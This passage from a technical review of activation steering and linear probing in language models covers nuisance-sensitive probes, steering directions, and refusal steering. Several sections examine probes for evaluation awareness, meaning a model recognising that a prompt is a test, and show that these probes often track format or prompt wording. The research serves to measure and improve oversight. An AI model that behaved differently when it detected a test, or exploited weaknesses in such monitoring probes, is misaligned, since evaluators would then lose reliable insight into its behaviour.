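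The distinction matters in practice because the most sensitive directions can do harm. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) define the error as −log p(y), where y is a single target token such as "Great" for positive sentiment. They calculate how sharply this error curves as the steering vector changes. The main term of their curvature matrix is G averaged over prompts, multiplied by the square of the steering strength. They then take a difference of means and remove its component in the 15 directions of greatest curvature.

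That part made up only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, but removing it improved the generated text in all 25 conditions. The improvement was clearest for refusal. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of harmful requests. The ordinary vector should have raised this rate but lowered it to 36–44%, depending on the layer. The cleaned vector raised it to 88–98%.

Azizi and colleagues also report that steering along the removed part alone reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 conditions, with the model favouring the wrong token on 53% to 100% of inputs. The lower end of that range is weak evidence of reversal, because steering along random directions did the same on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions.

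Causal probes keep the 128 most sensitive directions, whereas Azizi's group discards the top 15. Both can help if a sensitive direction is useful only when it is also well aligned, since one that points the wrong way mainly changes something else. Neither group compared the two methods, so this is only a plausible explanation.

### What a list of tokens leaves out

Measuring the error in the output still requires a proxy. Shafran and Geva put a token on a concept's list if it appears in the completions that express the concept and never in the neutral ones. With 243 training completions of each kind, an unrelated word can get on the list by appearing once in a completion that expresses the concept. A common word such as "not" is probably left off the refusal list, because neutral sentences contain it too. Azizi's group uses the single token "I" as its target for refusal, as in "I can't help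 with that", but "I" can also begin "I'd be happy to". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a similar example for methods that read activations through tokens, where the token "photo" alone doesn't show whether the concept is photoperiodism or something else.

The list doesn't always matter much. The matrix G doesn't involve r, so causal probes don't depend on the list, and the judge that preferred them read whole passages. Azizi's group repeated one experiment with six to eight tokens for each side of the concept. The sensitive directions overlapped substantially with the original ones (0.61 on a scale where 1 is identical), and the cleaned vector scored 0.83 for honesty instead of 0.85.

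If the right answer is known, its full text can replace the list. *ChainSearch* (2026) finds a steering vector by minimising the average −log p over the tokens of a correct final answer. It then tests the vector on newly generated responses, so the measure used to choose the vector isn't the only evidence that it works. This method suits puzzles and mathematics better than refusal, which has no single correct wording.

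### Local estimates and delayed effects

All these formulas use derivatives, which describe small changes. In the three-token example, edit A raises the probability of "cannot" from 0.2 by about 0.042. An operator who wants a probability of 0.5 might make the edit seven times as strong. The predicted probability is then 0.49, but the actual probability is 0.60.

The standard remedy is to take short steps and recalculate after each one. FishBack does this exactly on GPT-2 Small. On the 8-billion-parameter models, recalculating the Jacobian at every step would take too much compute, so Wang's group keeps it fixed. Even then, each case takes a few hundred partial runs of the model.

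The dependence on context is harder to treat as a flaw in the analysis. If the best direction really changes from one text to the next, a method with a fixed direction can't use the best one for every text, whether or not it measures the output. This would apply to most of the controllers in the second view, which adjust the size of the push for each input but not its direction.

An edit can also leave the next token unchanged and affect the text later. Shafran and Geva extend their formula by adding up the effects on the current prediction and the T that follow:

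Σₜ r·Δpₜ ≈ Σₜ r·F_t·J_t·v, for t = 0 to T

Here J_t is the Jacobian from the edited activation to the logits at position t, and F_t is the matrix F for the prediction at that position. Each term splits into the same three factors. They found that the effect of a single edit fades quickly with distance, so they stopped at eight positions beyond the edit.

However, this calculation feeds the model a fixed continuation, so it leaves out cases in which the edit changes one word and that word changes everything after it. Azizi's group let the models write their own text and found that the effects grew. On Mistral-7B, the KL divergence between steered and unsteered predictions became 3.8 times as large over 100 tokens. The two results are compatible, since the effect of one edit can fade while the effects of repeated steering and the changed text accumulate.

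The Jacobian lens also includes later effects but takes less compute. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes the lens as using an average Jacobian, which captures how a change to an activation typically affects the final layer at later positions. Researchers can calculate this average once and reuse it. But if the best directions vary as much as Shafran and Geva found, the average will often be wrong for a particular text.

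### Judging the whole answer

The most direct way to measure behaviour is to have a human or automated judge read the complete answer. The judge can recognise a refusal in any wording, but it needs the finished answer, so its verdict can't be used to correct the answer while the model is writing it. Token probabilities are available at every step, but experiments in a later section show that they can differ from the judge's verdict.

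One solution is to guide steering with a fast estimate and then use the judge to check whether the estimate helped. Shafran and Geva used this approach to choose where to steer. Before each new token, they estimated how much a push at each earlier position would raise the concept's probability, and they steered only the quarter of positions with the highest estimates. The judge then scored the finished text.

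Compared with steering a random quarter, this improved the score in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44% on average. Steering the quarter with the lowest estimates made the score 15.5% worse. Because the judge doesn't use the token lists, this is the best evidence that the estimate predicts something beyond its own definition. But it shows only that the estimate ranks positions usefully. A controller also needs the size of the estimate to be right, because it converts a shortfall into an amount of steering.

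## Does a linear probe measure the concept it is named after?

A judge can score only finished text, so a controller that acts while the model is writing usually relies on a probe's reading of the activation. Researchers name a probe after its training labels, so they call one trained on true and false statements a truth probe. But the probe learns whatever separates the two sets, and they may differ in ways other than truth.

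### Decodability, validity and reliability

A concept is decodable if a classifier can recover its labels from the activations of new texts. Accuracy and AUROC measure this, and many studies report little else. A reading is valid if it changes with the concept and stays the same when something else changes. It is reliable if repeating the measurement with other, equally acceptable choices, such as new test questions or a differently worded prompt, gives nearly the same result.

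A reading can have one of these properties without the others. A thermometer in direct sunlight that shows 27 degrees every afternoon while the room is at 21 is reliable but not valid. Its readings may still separate summer from winter almost perfectly, so the season is decodable from them.

### What earlier work on probes found

An early worry was that a probe might learn the task by itself, for example by memorising which words are nouns, whatever the activations contain about grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag and training probes to predict it. A probe can succeed at this only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. On real part-of-speech tags, using activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% and a small neural network 97.3%. On the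 random tags, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the network 92.8%, so the network's score on the real tags is much weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes. However, a control task detects only memorising, and a probe may instead read some other attribute in the activations.

A probe may also decode an attribute that the model does not use. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained linear classifiers to find an attribute in the language model BERT, removed the directions those classifiers used, and repeated this until no classifier beat guessing. Removing part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing information about where phrases start, which a probe had found with 85% accuracy, left it at 94.2%. When BERT had to predict hidden words, the same removal lowered accuracy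 by about one percentage point.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that a probe can rely on a nuisance even when the concept alone would give 100% accuracy. The proof covers max-margin training, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if trained long enough on separable data.

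Suppose an activation has two entries, one for the concept and one for a nuisance. The examples with the concept are (1, 1) and (3, −1), and those without it are (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). A probe that uses only the first entry classifies all four correctly, and the nearest example is 1 unit from its boundary. A probe that weights both entries by 0.71 also classifies all four correctly, but its nearest example is 1.41 units away, so max-margin training selects this probe. If only the nuisance changes, so that (1, 1) becomes (1, −1), the probe's reading falls from 1.41 to 0, which is on the boundary. In general, a max-margin probe uses the nuisance whenever the nuisance predicts the label for the examples nearest the boundary.

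This result also undermines amnesic probing, because removing a direction that mixes two attributes damages both. Kumar's group removed a concept from classifiers that didn't use it, and the classifiers' accuracy still fell. In one dataset, it fell to chance level whenever the concept was correlated with the classifier's task.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how much of a probe's accuracy can come from things that merely accompany the concept. They used an image-recognition network and 148 kinds of object. For horses, for example, they trained an ordinary probe, collected images without a horse that it wrongly flagged, and trained a second probe with those images as its "horse" examples. Probes of this second kind detected the real objects with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two kinds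 of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The ordinary probes had only 50 examples of each class, so the overlap might shrink with more data.

Truth probes in language models can fail in a similar way. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes from layer 4 onwards separated true from false statements of this kind almost perfectly. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning that they ranked nearly all the false statements above the true ones. A direction that tracks whether the city is in the named country, regardless of the "not", would produce this result. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement well, but test scores on the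 original kind did not reveal this difference.

### Equally accurate probes with different nuisances

These results show that an accurate probe can rely on a nuisance. Klein asked how much probes of equal accuracy differ in this reliance. The reasoning behind the study, introduced in the first section, compares a score T with a score T + αN. For example, for a restaurant review, let T be 1 if the service is good and 0 if it is bad, let N be the same for the food, and let α be 0.6.

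| Service | Food | Score T | Score T + 0.6N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Good | 1 | 1.6 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | 0.6 |
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the lowest score with good service is 1 and the highest with bad service is 0.6, so the AUROC is 1, as it is for T alone. The AUROC is 1 for any α between 0 and 1. But if the food improves and the service doesn't, the score from T alone doesn't change, while the score in the last column rises by 0.6. When the four kinds of review are equally common, that increase is 60% of the average gap between good and bad service.

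Klein measured this ratio, the nuisance shift, in real probes. It is the average change in the score when only the nuisance changes, divided by the average gap between the two classes. A shift of 0 means that changing the nuisance has no net effect on the score, and a shift of 1 means that it moves the score as far as changing the concept does. For each of four pairs of concept and nuisance, Klein trained 70 standard probes in each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, varying the layer and training recipe. In the main tests, the nuisance agreed with the concept in 90% of the training texts. This is close to the natural rate for the pair whose concept is profession (surgeon or nurse) and whose nuisance is gender, since 85% of the surgeons in the data are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

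The measurement depends on edits that change only the nuisance. For restaurant reviews, Klein used existing edits in which people had rewritten the opinion of the food. For biographies, a language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. For product reviews, the model added or removed either a negation ("doesn't work" became "fails") or a reference to the writer ("Would recommend" became "I would recommend").

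Two language models, one of which had edited the biographies and product reviews, then judged each pair of texts without being told which one was the edit or what it should change. Klein kept an edit only if both judges found the concept unchanged, the nuisance changed, and no other major change in meaning or loss of fluency. For product reviews, Klein checked the nuisance with a word list instead, and the judges also had to find the strength of the opinion unchanged. On restaurant reviews, where people had labelled the originals and the edits, 94% of the accepted edits were correct by the human labels, compared with 83% of all the edits judged. Klein also planted errors in accepted edits, and 6% to 8% of the reversed opinions got past both judges.

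As a baseline, placebo edits replaced neutral words with synonyms, which moved the scores by only 0.01 to 0.06 of the class gap. The table shows the nuisance shift among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Concept | Nuisance | Accepted edits | Shift in Qwen | Shift in Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service in restaurant reviews | Opinion of the food | 86 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
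| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,451 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | First person | 736 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 834 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

Rewriting only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score from Qwen's restaurant probes more than halfway to the other class. These figures come from few edits, but the filter didn't create the effect, since the shifts were larger when Klein included all 210 human edits. The negation results are the least certain, because two other language models judged 12% to 22% of the accepted edits faulty.

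A probe can have a high overall AUROC and still do badly on mixed reviews. When Klein tested the restaurant probes only on reviews that praised the service and criticised the food, or the reverse, the near-best Qwen probes had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.69, so some did worse than chance. The overall AUROC could still reach 0.966 because such reviews make up only a tenth of the data when the nuisance agrees with the concept 90% of the time. A test on toxicity, a common target for steering, gave a similar result. The most accurate toxicity probes tended to score harmless comments about Muslims or LGBTQ people above toxic comments that mentioned neither group.

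Choosing a more accurate probe does not reliably reduce nuisance shift. Klein calculated the rank correlation between AUROC and nuisance shift across all probes within 0.05 of the best. It was −0.61 for restaurant reviews in Gemma, where more accurate probes tended to be less sensitive to the food, but +0.38 for the biographies in the same model, where they tended to be more sensitive to gender.

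### Where the nuisance comes from

In product reviews, a correlation in the training sample was enough to make probes pick up a nuisance, even one with little natural association with the concept. Klein sampled the training texts so that each of two nuisances, negation and the first person, agreed with the concept 90% of the time. Negation normally appears in 64% of bad reviews and 30% of good ones, while the first person appears about equally often in both. If natural associations in language caused the effect, negation should have produced the larger shift. But the median shift was 0.12 to 0.17 for the first person and only 0.05 to 0.06 for negation.

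Removing that correlation reduced the net shift, as expected. When the nuisance was equally common in both classes of training text, the net shift among the near-best probes fell to within 0.08 of zero for biographies and product reviews. For restaurant reviews in Qwen, it fell to between 0.02 and 0.28.

An average shift near zero can result from large shifts in opposite directions. On the restaurant reviews, a typical Qwen probe trained on the balanced sample had a net shift of 0.07, but the average size of its shift, ignoring direction, was 0.25. The placebo figure was 0.06, but the placebo edits were also smaller. This matters for steering because a controller acts on individual readings.

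Klein traces part of the remaining sensitivity to the geometry of the activations. The directions for good service and good food had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, so better food also moves an activation along the service direction. Balanced training data cannot remove a nuisance that the model represents in nearly the same direction as the concept. In an artificial dataset with balanced training, increasing the overlap between the two directions raised the nuisance shift of standard probes by more than 0.8 but changed their AUROC by at most 0.03.

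### Testing for a known nuisance and reducing it

Klein argues that accuracy is a poor guide to a probe's sensitivity to a particular nuisance, but explicitly does not claim that probes are invalid. Researchers can measure that sensitivity and choose the probe with the highest AUROC on texts where the concept and nuisance labels differ, rather than the one with the highest AUROC overall. This requires nuisance labels on a development set but no edited texts.

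Klein also erased the nuisance before training probes, by estimating the direction in which it moves activations within each class and projecting that direction out. The table gives the nuisance shift of the probe that each procedure selected, averaged over three training samples.

| Concept and nuisance | Model | Highest AUROC overall | Highest AUROC on conflicting texts | The same, with erased probes available |
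| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service, food | Qwen | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| | Gemma | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Occupation, gender | Qwen | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| | Gemma | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Sentiment, first person | Qwen | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| | Gemma | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Sentiment, negation | Qwen | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| | Gemma | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The average drop in AUROC was at most 0.012 for selection alone and 0.007 with erasure. This small loss is well worth accepting for gender, where the shift nearly disappears. The result is less satisfactory for food, where a third of the class gap remains in Qwen. On the toxicity data, selection with erasure lowered AUROC more, by about 0.035, because the nuisance helped predict the label there.

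Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found a larger problem and a larger improvement. The concept was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that its prompt is a test and not a request from a real user. The usual training data compare benchmark questions with user prompts, but the two also differ in format because many benchmark questions are multiple choice. Devbunova had a language model rewrite user prompts in benchmark format, used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as casually worded tests, and then trained a second probe on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how many prompts each probe classified as evaluations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

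| Prompt | Correct label | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark question | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casually worded test | Evaluation | 0% | 100% |
| User prompt | Deployment | 0% | 0% |
| User prompt in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe was therefore detecting format almost exclusively, and breaking the link between format and label corrected most of its errors. It's less clear that the second probe detects whether a prompt is an evaluation. Neither probe classified any prompt from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as an evaluation, although both benchmarks are tests. The second probe may partly have learned to recognise the sources of its training prompts.

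All these remedies deal only with nuisances that someone has thought of and labelled. Klein tested one nuisance at a time, so a probe that passes a test may still respond to other nuisances.

### A direction that changes with the prompt

The most detailed test of reliability also comes from work on evaluation awareness. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025; not the group behind PID steering) built a difference-of-means probe for Llama-3.3-70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. The probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. The group concluded that the probe had found a meaningful feature.

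Those baselines rule out only a few simple cues. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, showed that a classifier using only word counts reaches an AUROC of 0.993 on the same test set. The prompts labelled as tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are user requests, so words like "choices" and "write" distinguish them. A high AUROC on this set is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents evaluation. Noël also took a published set of probes for four smaller models and rebuilt their directions with randomly swapped labels, which carry no information about evaluation. These directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores on average.

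Noël's main experiment examined the choice of prompt. To find a direction for evaluation awareness, researchers give a model the same tasks after two kinds of introduction, one announcing a test and the other describing ordinary use, and take the difference between the average activations. Many introductions would serve equally well. Noël wrote six of each kind, giving 36 pairs, and kept the task text identical down to the byte. A model's score is how far the AUROC is from 0.5 at the model's best layer. Other researchers have used this score to study whether larger models are more aware of being tested, and two published studies reached opposite conclusions.

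The next table shows scores for four sizes of Qwen2.5. The three rows differ only in the introduction for ordinary use. They all use the same test introduction, which describes a trial that human supervisors are watching.

| Introduction for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
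| Service answering an app's requests | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who used the first introduction would conclude that awareness increases with size, while one who used the third would conclude that it decreases. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative, and both published results fall within the range of these correlations.

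Because correlations over four models could be noise, Noël split the test questions into two halves and recalculated the trend for each pair of introductions. The trends from the two halves had a correlation of 0.78, so the choice of questions does not explain the differences. The correlations also took both signs across six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2, although most were positive (67% for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2).

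The directions also differ between pairs of introductions. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. If all 36 pairs isolated the same concept, their directions should be much closer together. Directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, partly because the task text is identical on both sides of the subtraction and mostly cancels out.

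The problem is milder for truth directions. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements after a question such as "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular. But probes trained with differently worded questions agreed closely. For truth, the wording of the question seems to matter much less than whether there is one. Noël's low figure may therefore not apply to every concept.

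### Why more prompts help and more questions do not

Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains the method for researchers who use language models to grade learners' texts. The object of measurement is whatever the scores are meant to compare, such as texts in Kishore's case and models in Noël's. A facet is any condition the tester could reasonably have chosen differently, such as the prompt or the test questions. The method estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from the objects, from each facet, and from combinations of them.

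A ranking becomes unreliable when marks depend on the particular combination of examiner and essay. A strict examiner who takes five marks off every essay leaves the order of the students unchanged. But if one examiner rewards bold arguments and another rewards careful ones, the order depends on who does the marking. The solution is to average over several examiners rather than set more essays for the same one.

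Noël found the second kind of problem. Only 0.8% of the variation in the scores came from differences between the models, and far more came from models responding differently to different introductions. The generalizability coefficient shows what this means for a ranking. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ranking would come out the same under other acceptable conditions:

Eρ² = V_m / (V_m + V_mp/k + V_mq/n + V_r/(k·n))

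V_m is the variance between models, V_mp is the variance from models responding differently to prompts, V_mq is the variance from models responding differently to questions, and V_r is the remaining variance. The study uses k pairs of introductions and n blocks of 100 questions. Noël's results imply that if V_m is 1, V_mp is roughly 46, V_mq roughly 3.4 and V_r roughly 5.

With one pair and one block, the coefficient is 1/(1 + 46 + 3.4 + 5), or about 0.018. Unlimited questions remove the last two terms but leave the 46, so the coefficient rises only to 1/47, or 0.021. Unlimited introductions remove the 46, and with the study's 400 questions the coefficient approaches 1/(1 + 3.4/4), or 0.54. Adding questions is therefore worthwhile only once there are many introductions.

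This design can't reach 0.80, the usual standard for a reliable ranking, with any number of introductions. Noël estimates that about nine pairs would be enough if the models differed as much as published scores suggest. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from only four models. On OLMo-2, differences between models accounted for 13.1% of the variation, and a single pair gave a coefficient of 0.26, still far below 0.80.

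Unreported technical choices also affect the results. Noël compared 12 implementations of the same published procedure, each differing in details such as which layers it included and how it treated blank tokens. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variation, more than any other single source.

High reliability would not establish validity. Kishore demonstrates this with simulated grades that have a deliberate bias towards longer answers. Averaging over four prompts and three models gives a reliability coefficient of 0.93, and the grades agree well with those of human raters, but neither result reveals the bias. The bias even makes the grades look more reliable, because every grader shares it and the method counts it as a real difference between texts. Kishore detects it only by checking whether the models give longer answers higher grades than people do.

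### What a controller needs from a reading

The 0.8% does not apply directly to a controller, which works inside one model, but the angle between directions does. Two teams could build probes for the same concept from equally sensible prompts and get directions with a cosine similarity of 0.37. Pushing an activation by 1 along the first team's direction would then raise the second team's reading by only 0.37. The next section covers the separate question of which direction changes behaviour.

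Controllers also depend on the size of a reading, whereas AUROC tests only the order. Suppose three texts have readings of 1, 2 and 3. Cubing the readings gives 1, 8 and 27, which leaves the order and the AUROC unchanged. But raising the first text's reading to match the second's now takes a change of 7 instead of 1, and raising the second's to match the third's takes a change of 19. A probe that ranks texts perfectly may therefore still have a distorted scale.

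The zero point is equally uncertain. Generalizability theory has a separate coefficient, Φ, for uses where the level of a score matters as well as the order. Φ also counts shifts that affect every object alike as error, so it can't be higher than the coefficient for ranking. In Kishore's simulation, the average grade varied from 2.47 to 3.04 on a scale from 0 to 5, depending only on the wording of the prompt. With a fixed target of 2.8, the average text would be above the target for one prompt and below it for another.

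The reading must also respond correctly when the state changes. With the score T + 0.6N and a target of 1, a review with good service and bad food has no measured error. If the food improves, the error becomes −0.6 and the controller pushes the service score down, although the service has not changed.

Klein's edits test this kind of response directly, and part of the result favours probes. When people rewrote the opinion of the service, the near-best probes' readings moved by 0.84 to 1.19 times the class gap, close to the ideal of 1. However, the service in these tests was either good or bad, so the edits check only the two ends of the scale. They also change the text the model reads, whereas steering changes the activation itself.

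## Is the direction that detects a concept the direction that changes it?

A controller that reads a concept with a probe also needs a direction in which to push the activation. Even an accurate probe's weights can be a poor choice for this direction, although they are the obvious one and the minimum-norm edit of the second view uses them both to read the concept and to change it.

### Filters and patterns

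The statistical reason comes from brain imaging, where researchers train classifiers to infer from a recording what a person is doing. In 2014, Haufe and colleagues pointed out that the weights of such a classifier do not show where the relevant activity is. The weights form a filter that extracts a signal from noisy measurements, while the activation pattern describes how the measurements change when the signal changes.

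A later imaging study, *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, illustrates this with two measurements. The first is the quantity of interest minus some noise, and the second is the noise itself. Their sum equals the quantity exactly, so a linear model predicting it gives both measurements a weight of 1, even though the noise is unrelated to the quantity.

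The same thing can happen with activations. Suppose an activation has two entries, and the concept raises the first by 1 on average but leaves the second unchanged. The difference of means is then Δμ = (1, 0). Suppose also that, within each group, both entries have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The within-class covariance is

Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

If the activations follow normal distributions with this covariance, the linear probe with the highest AUROC has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹·Δμ, known as the Fisher discriminant. Here that is (1, −0.9), which is 42 degrees away from the difference of means. Subtracting 0.9 times the second entry cancels noise, which reduces the variance of the score from 1 to 0.19 and leaves the gap between the groups at 1. The probe therefore has an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with 0.76 for the difference of means.

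Multiplying the filter's weights by the covariance recovers the pattern. In the example, Σ·(1, −0.9) = (0.19, 0), which points along the difference of means. Using the covariance of all the activations instead of the within-group covariance changes only the length of the result.

Now suppose a controller has to raise the probe's reading by 1, the size of the gap. The minimum-norm edit along the probe's weights is (0.55, −0.50). This edit brings the measured error to zero, but it raises the first entry by only 0.55 and lowers the second, which the concept doesn't affect. The edit (1, 0) is longer, but it changes the activation exactly as the concept does on average. Only experiments can show whether the model's behaviour follows the pattern too.

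### Fourteen directions between a probe and the difference of means

Earlier studies usually compared one trained probe with the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker tested a series of directions that leads from one to the other:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹·Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the covariance matters and the direction cancels noise. When λ is very large, the covariance hardly matters and the direction is practically the difference of means. In the two-entry example, setting λ to 0, 1 and 10 gives directions 42, 24 and 5 degrees from the difference of means, with AUROCs of 0.95, 0.87 and 0.78.

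λ can't be 0 in a real model. Activations have thousands of entries, and the researchers had fewer examples than entries, so the estimated covariance has no inverse. They expressed λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per entry, so that its values are comparable across models.

The main experiment compared 14 directions at one layer, slightly before the middle, in each of three models. For truthfulness, the probe was applied to TruthfulQA questions followed by a true or false answer. The steering effect was the change in the difference in log-likelihood between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, the probe was applied to Yelp reviews. The steering effect was the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones, after the opening of a review and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". For each model and concept, the directions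 were compared at the same side effect, which ranged from 0.0013 to 0.0028 nats.

The next table shows which values of λ gave results within one standard error of the best. The last two columns give the steering effect at λ = τ as a share of the effect of the difference of means. The "matched" column comes from a control experiment that used the same kind of text for probing and steering.

| Concept | Model | Best λ for probing | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at λ = τ, matched |
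| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | τ–3τ | 316τ | 21% | 29% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | τ | 100τ–316τ | 25% | 19% |
| | Gemma-3-12B | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 3τ | 32τ | 76% | 22% |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 3τ | 32τ | 79% | 34% |
| | Gemma-3-12B | τ | 10τ–32τ | 100% | 54% |

In all six cases, the direction that steered best was closer to the difference of means than the direction that detected the concept best. The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means reached 0.60 to 0.89.

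How much the choice of direction affected steering depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means, and no other direction was clearly better than it. For sentiment, the best probe had 99% to 111% of the effect of the difference of means. An intermediate direction, chosen on half of the test data, did 27% to 56% better on the other half.

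If only the part of a push that lies along the difference of means affects behaviour, the effect should be proportional to the cosine between the push and the difference of means, which accounts for most of these results. At the probe end of the series, that cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46. The side-effect limit allowed pushes in those directions to be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which makes up for only part of the loss. For example, a push with a cosine of 0.25 and 1.5 times the strength would have about 38% (0.25 × 1.5) of the effect of a push along the difference of means.

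This calculation correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six cases. But at λ = 100τ it underestimated the effect on sentiment in Llama (112% predicted, 129% measured) and Qwen (119% predicted, 151% measured), so some of the push perpendicular to the difference of means must have steered the model too.

In Gemma, the most extreme case, the difference-of-means direction barely separated the two groups (AUROC 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment), but steering along it still changed the model's preferences. A direction can therefore steer a model even if it detects the concept poorly.

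The pattern does not depend on the choice of layer. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, using six directions. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was an early layer of Llama, where the difference of means did not steer truthfulness. In 55 combinations, the best ranges for probing and steering did not overlap. Rotating the activation instead of adding a vector gave the same result in the four cases where rotation could reach the chosen side effect.

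### The control with matched texts

In the main experiment, the sentiment probe read up to 120 words of a review, but steering began at the end of a much shorter prompt. This difference in text might explain why the best directions for detection and steering differed. In the control, the sentiment probe read the steering prompt itself, and both parts of the truthfulness test used the same template.

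The separation remained in all six cases, but for sentiment the direction at λ = τ now had only 22% to 54% of the effect of the difference of means. The advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. Sentiment had therefore looked like an exception largely because of the different texts. However, the best sentiment probe had also moved. In Llama it was now at λ = 32τ, so the 22% figure no longer describes the best probe there.

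For truthfulness in Gemma, however, the direction at λ = τ steered 30% better than the difference of means, mainly because the difference of means had lost two thirds of its effect after the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt. Even there, the best directions for steering (3τ to 10τ) were closer to the difference of means than the best directions for probing were.

These results are good evidence that the most accurate direction in the series is not the best one for steering, but they do not show that the difference of means is always the best alternative. They also cover only two concepts in full. On a third, whether the model can answer a factual question, the best probe raised abstention on uncertain wrong answers about as much as the difference of means did in Qwen (28 against 30 percentage points) and Gemma (18 for both), but less in Llama (32 against 44). Sadeghi and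 Becker also calculated their probes from a formula, and a logistic-regression probe trained on few examples can point in another direction.

### Carrying directions from one model to another

A steering direction is a change added to an activation, while a probe computes a number from an activation, so the two transfer differently from a model A to a model B. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit one linear map from A's activations to B's and another from B's to A's. A steering direction δ in A becomes M_A→B·δ in B. A probe with weights w applies to B's activation only after that activation is converted into A's, which is equivalent to applying the weights (M_B→A)ᵀ·w directly to B's activation.

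After this conversion, probes kept 81% to 91% of the new model's above-chance AUROC. Converted differences of means had 44% to 93% of the effect of the new model's own differences of means, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a probe near the maximum AUROC can lose much of its separation between classes while its AUROC falls only slightly. After a correction for this, the probes still did better in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

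Gemma is again the clearest example. Its difference of means had 62% to 81% of the effect of the other models' own directions when converted as a steering direction, but between −13% and 7% when converted as a probe.

### Detecting invented entities without refusing

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report a larger gap between detection and control. They asked Gemma-2-2B about real and invented things, with questions like "What is the capital of Norlandia?". From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe perfectly separated 50 questions of each kind. The model still made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

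The group built a detection direction and a refusal direction from the model's output vectors, which produce each token's score. The detection direction is the average vector of five cautious openings, such as "Unfortunately", minus that of five confident ones, such as "Paris". The refusal direction is the average for "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" minus the average for "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". The detection direction separated invented from real things almost perfectly, but its cosine with the refusal direction was only 0.12, an angle of 83 degrees. A difference-of-means direction had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction, and pushing along it made refusals rarer.

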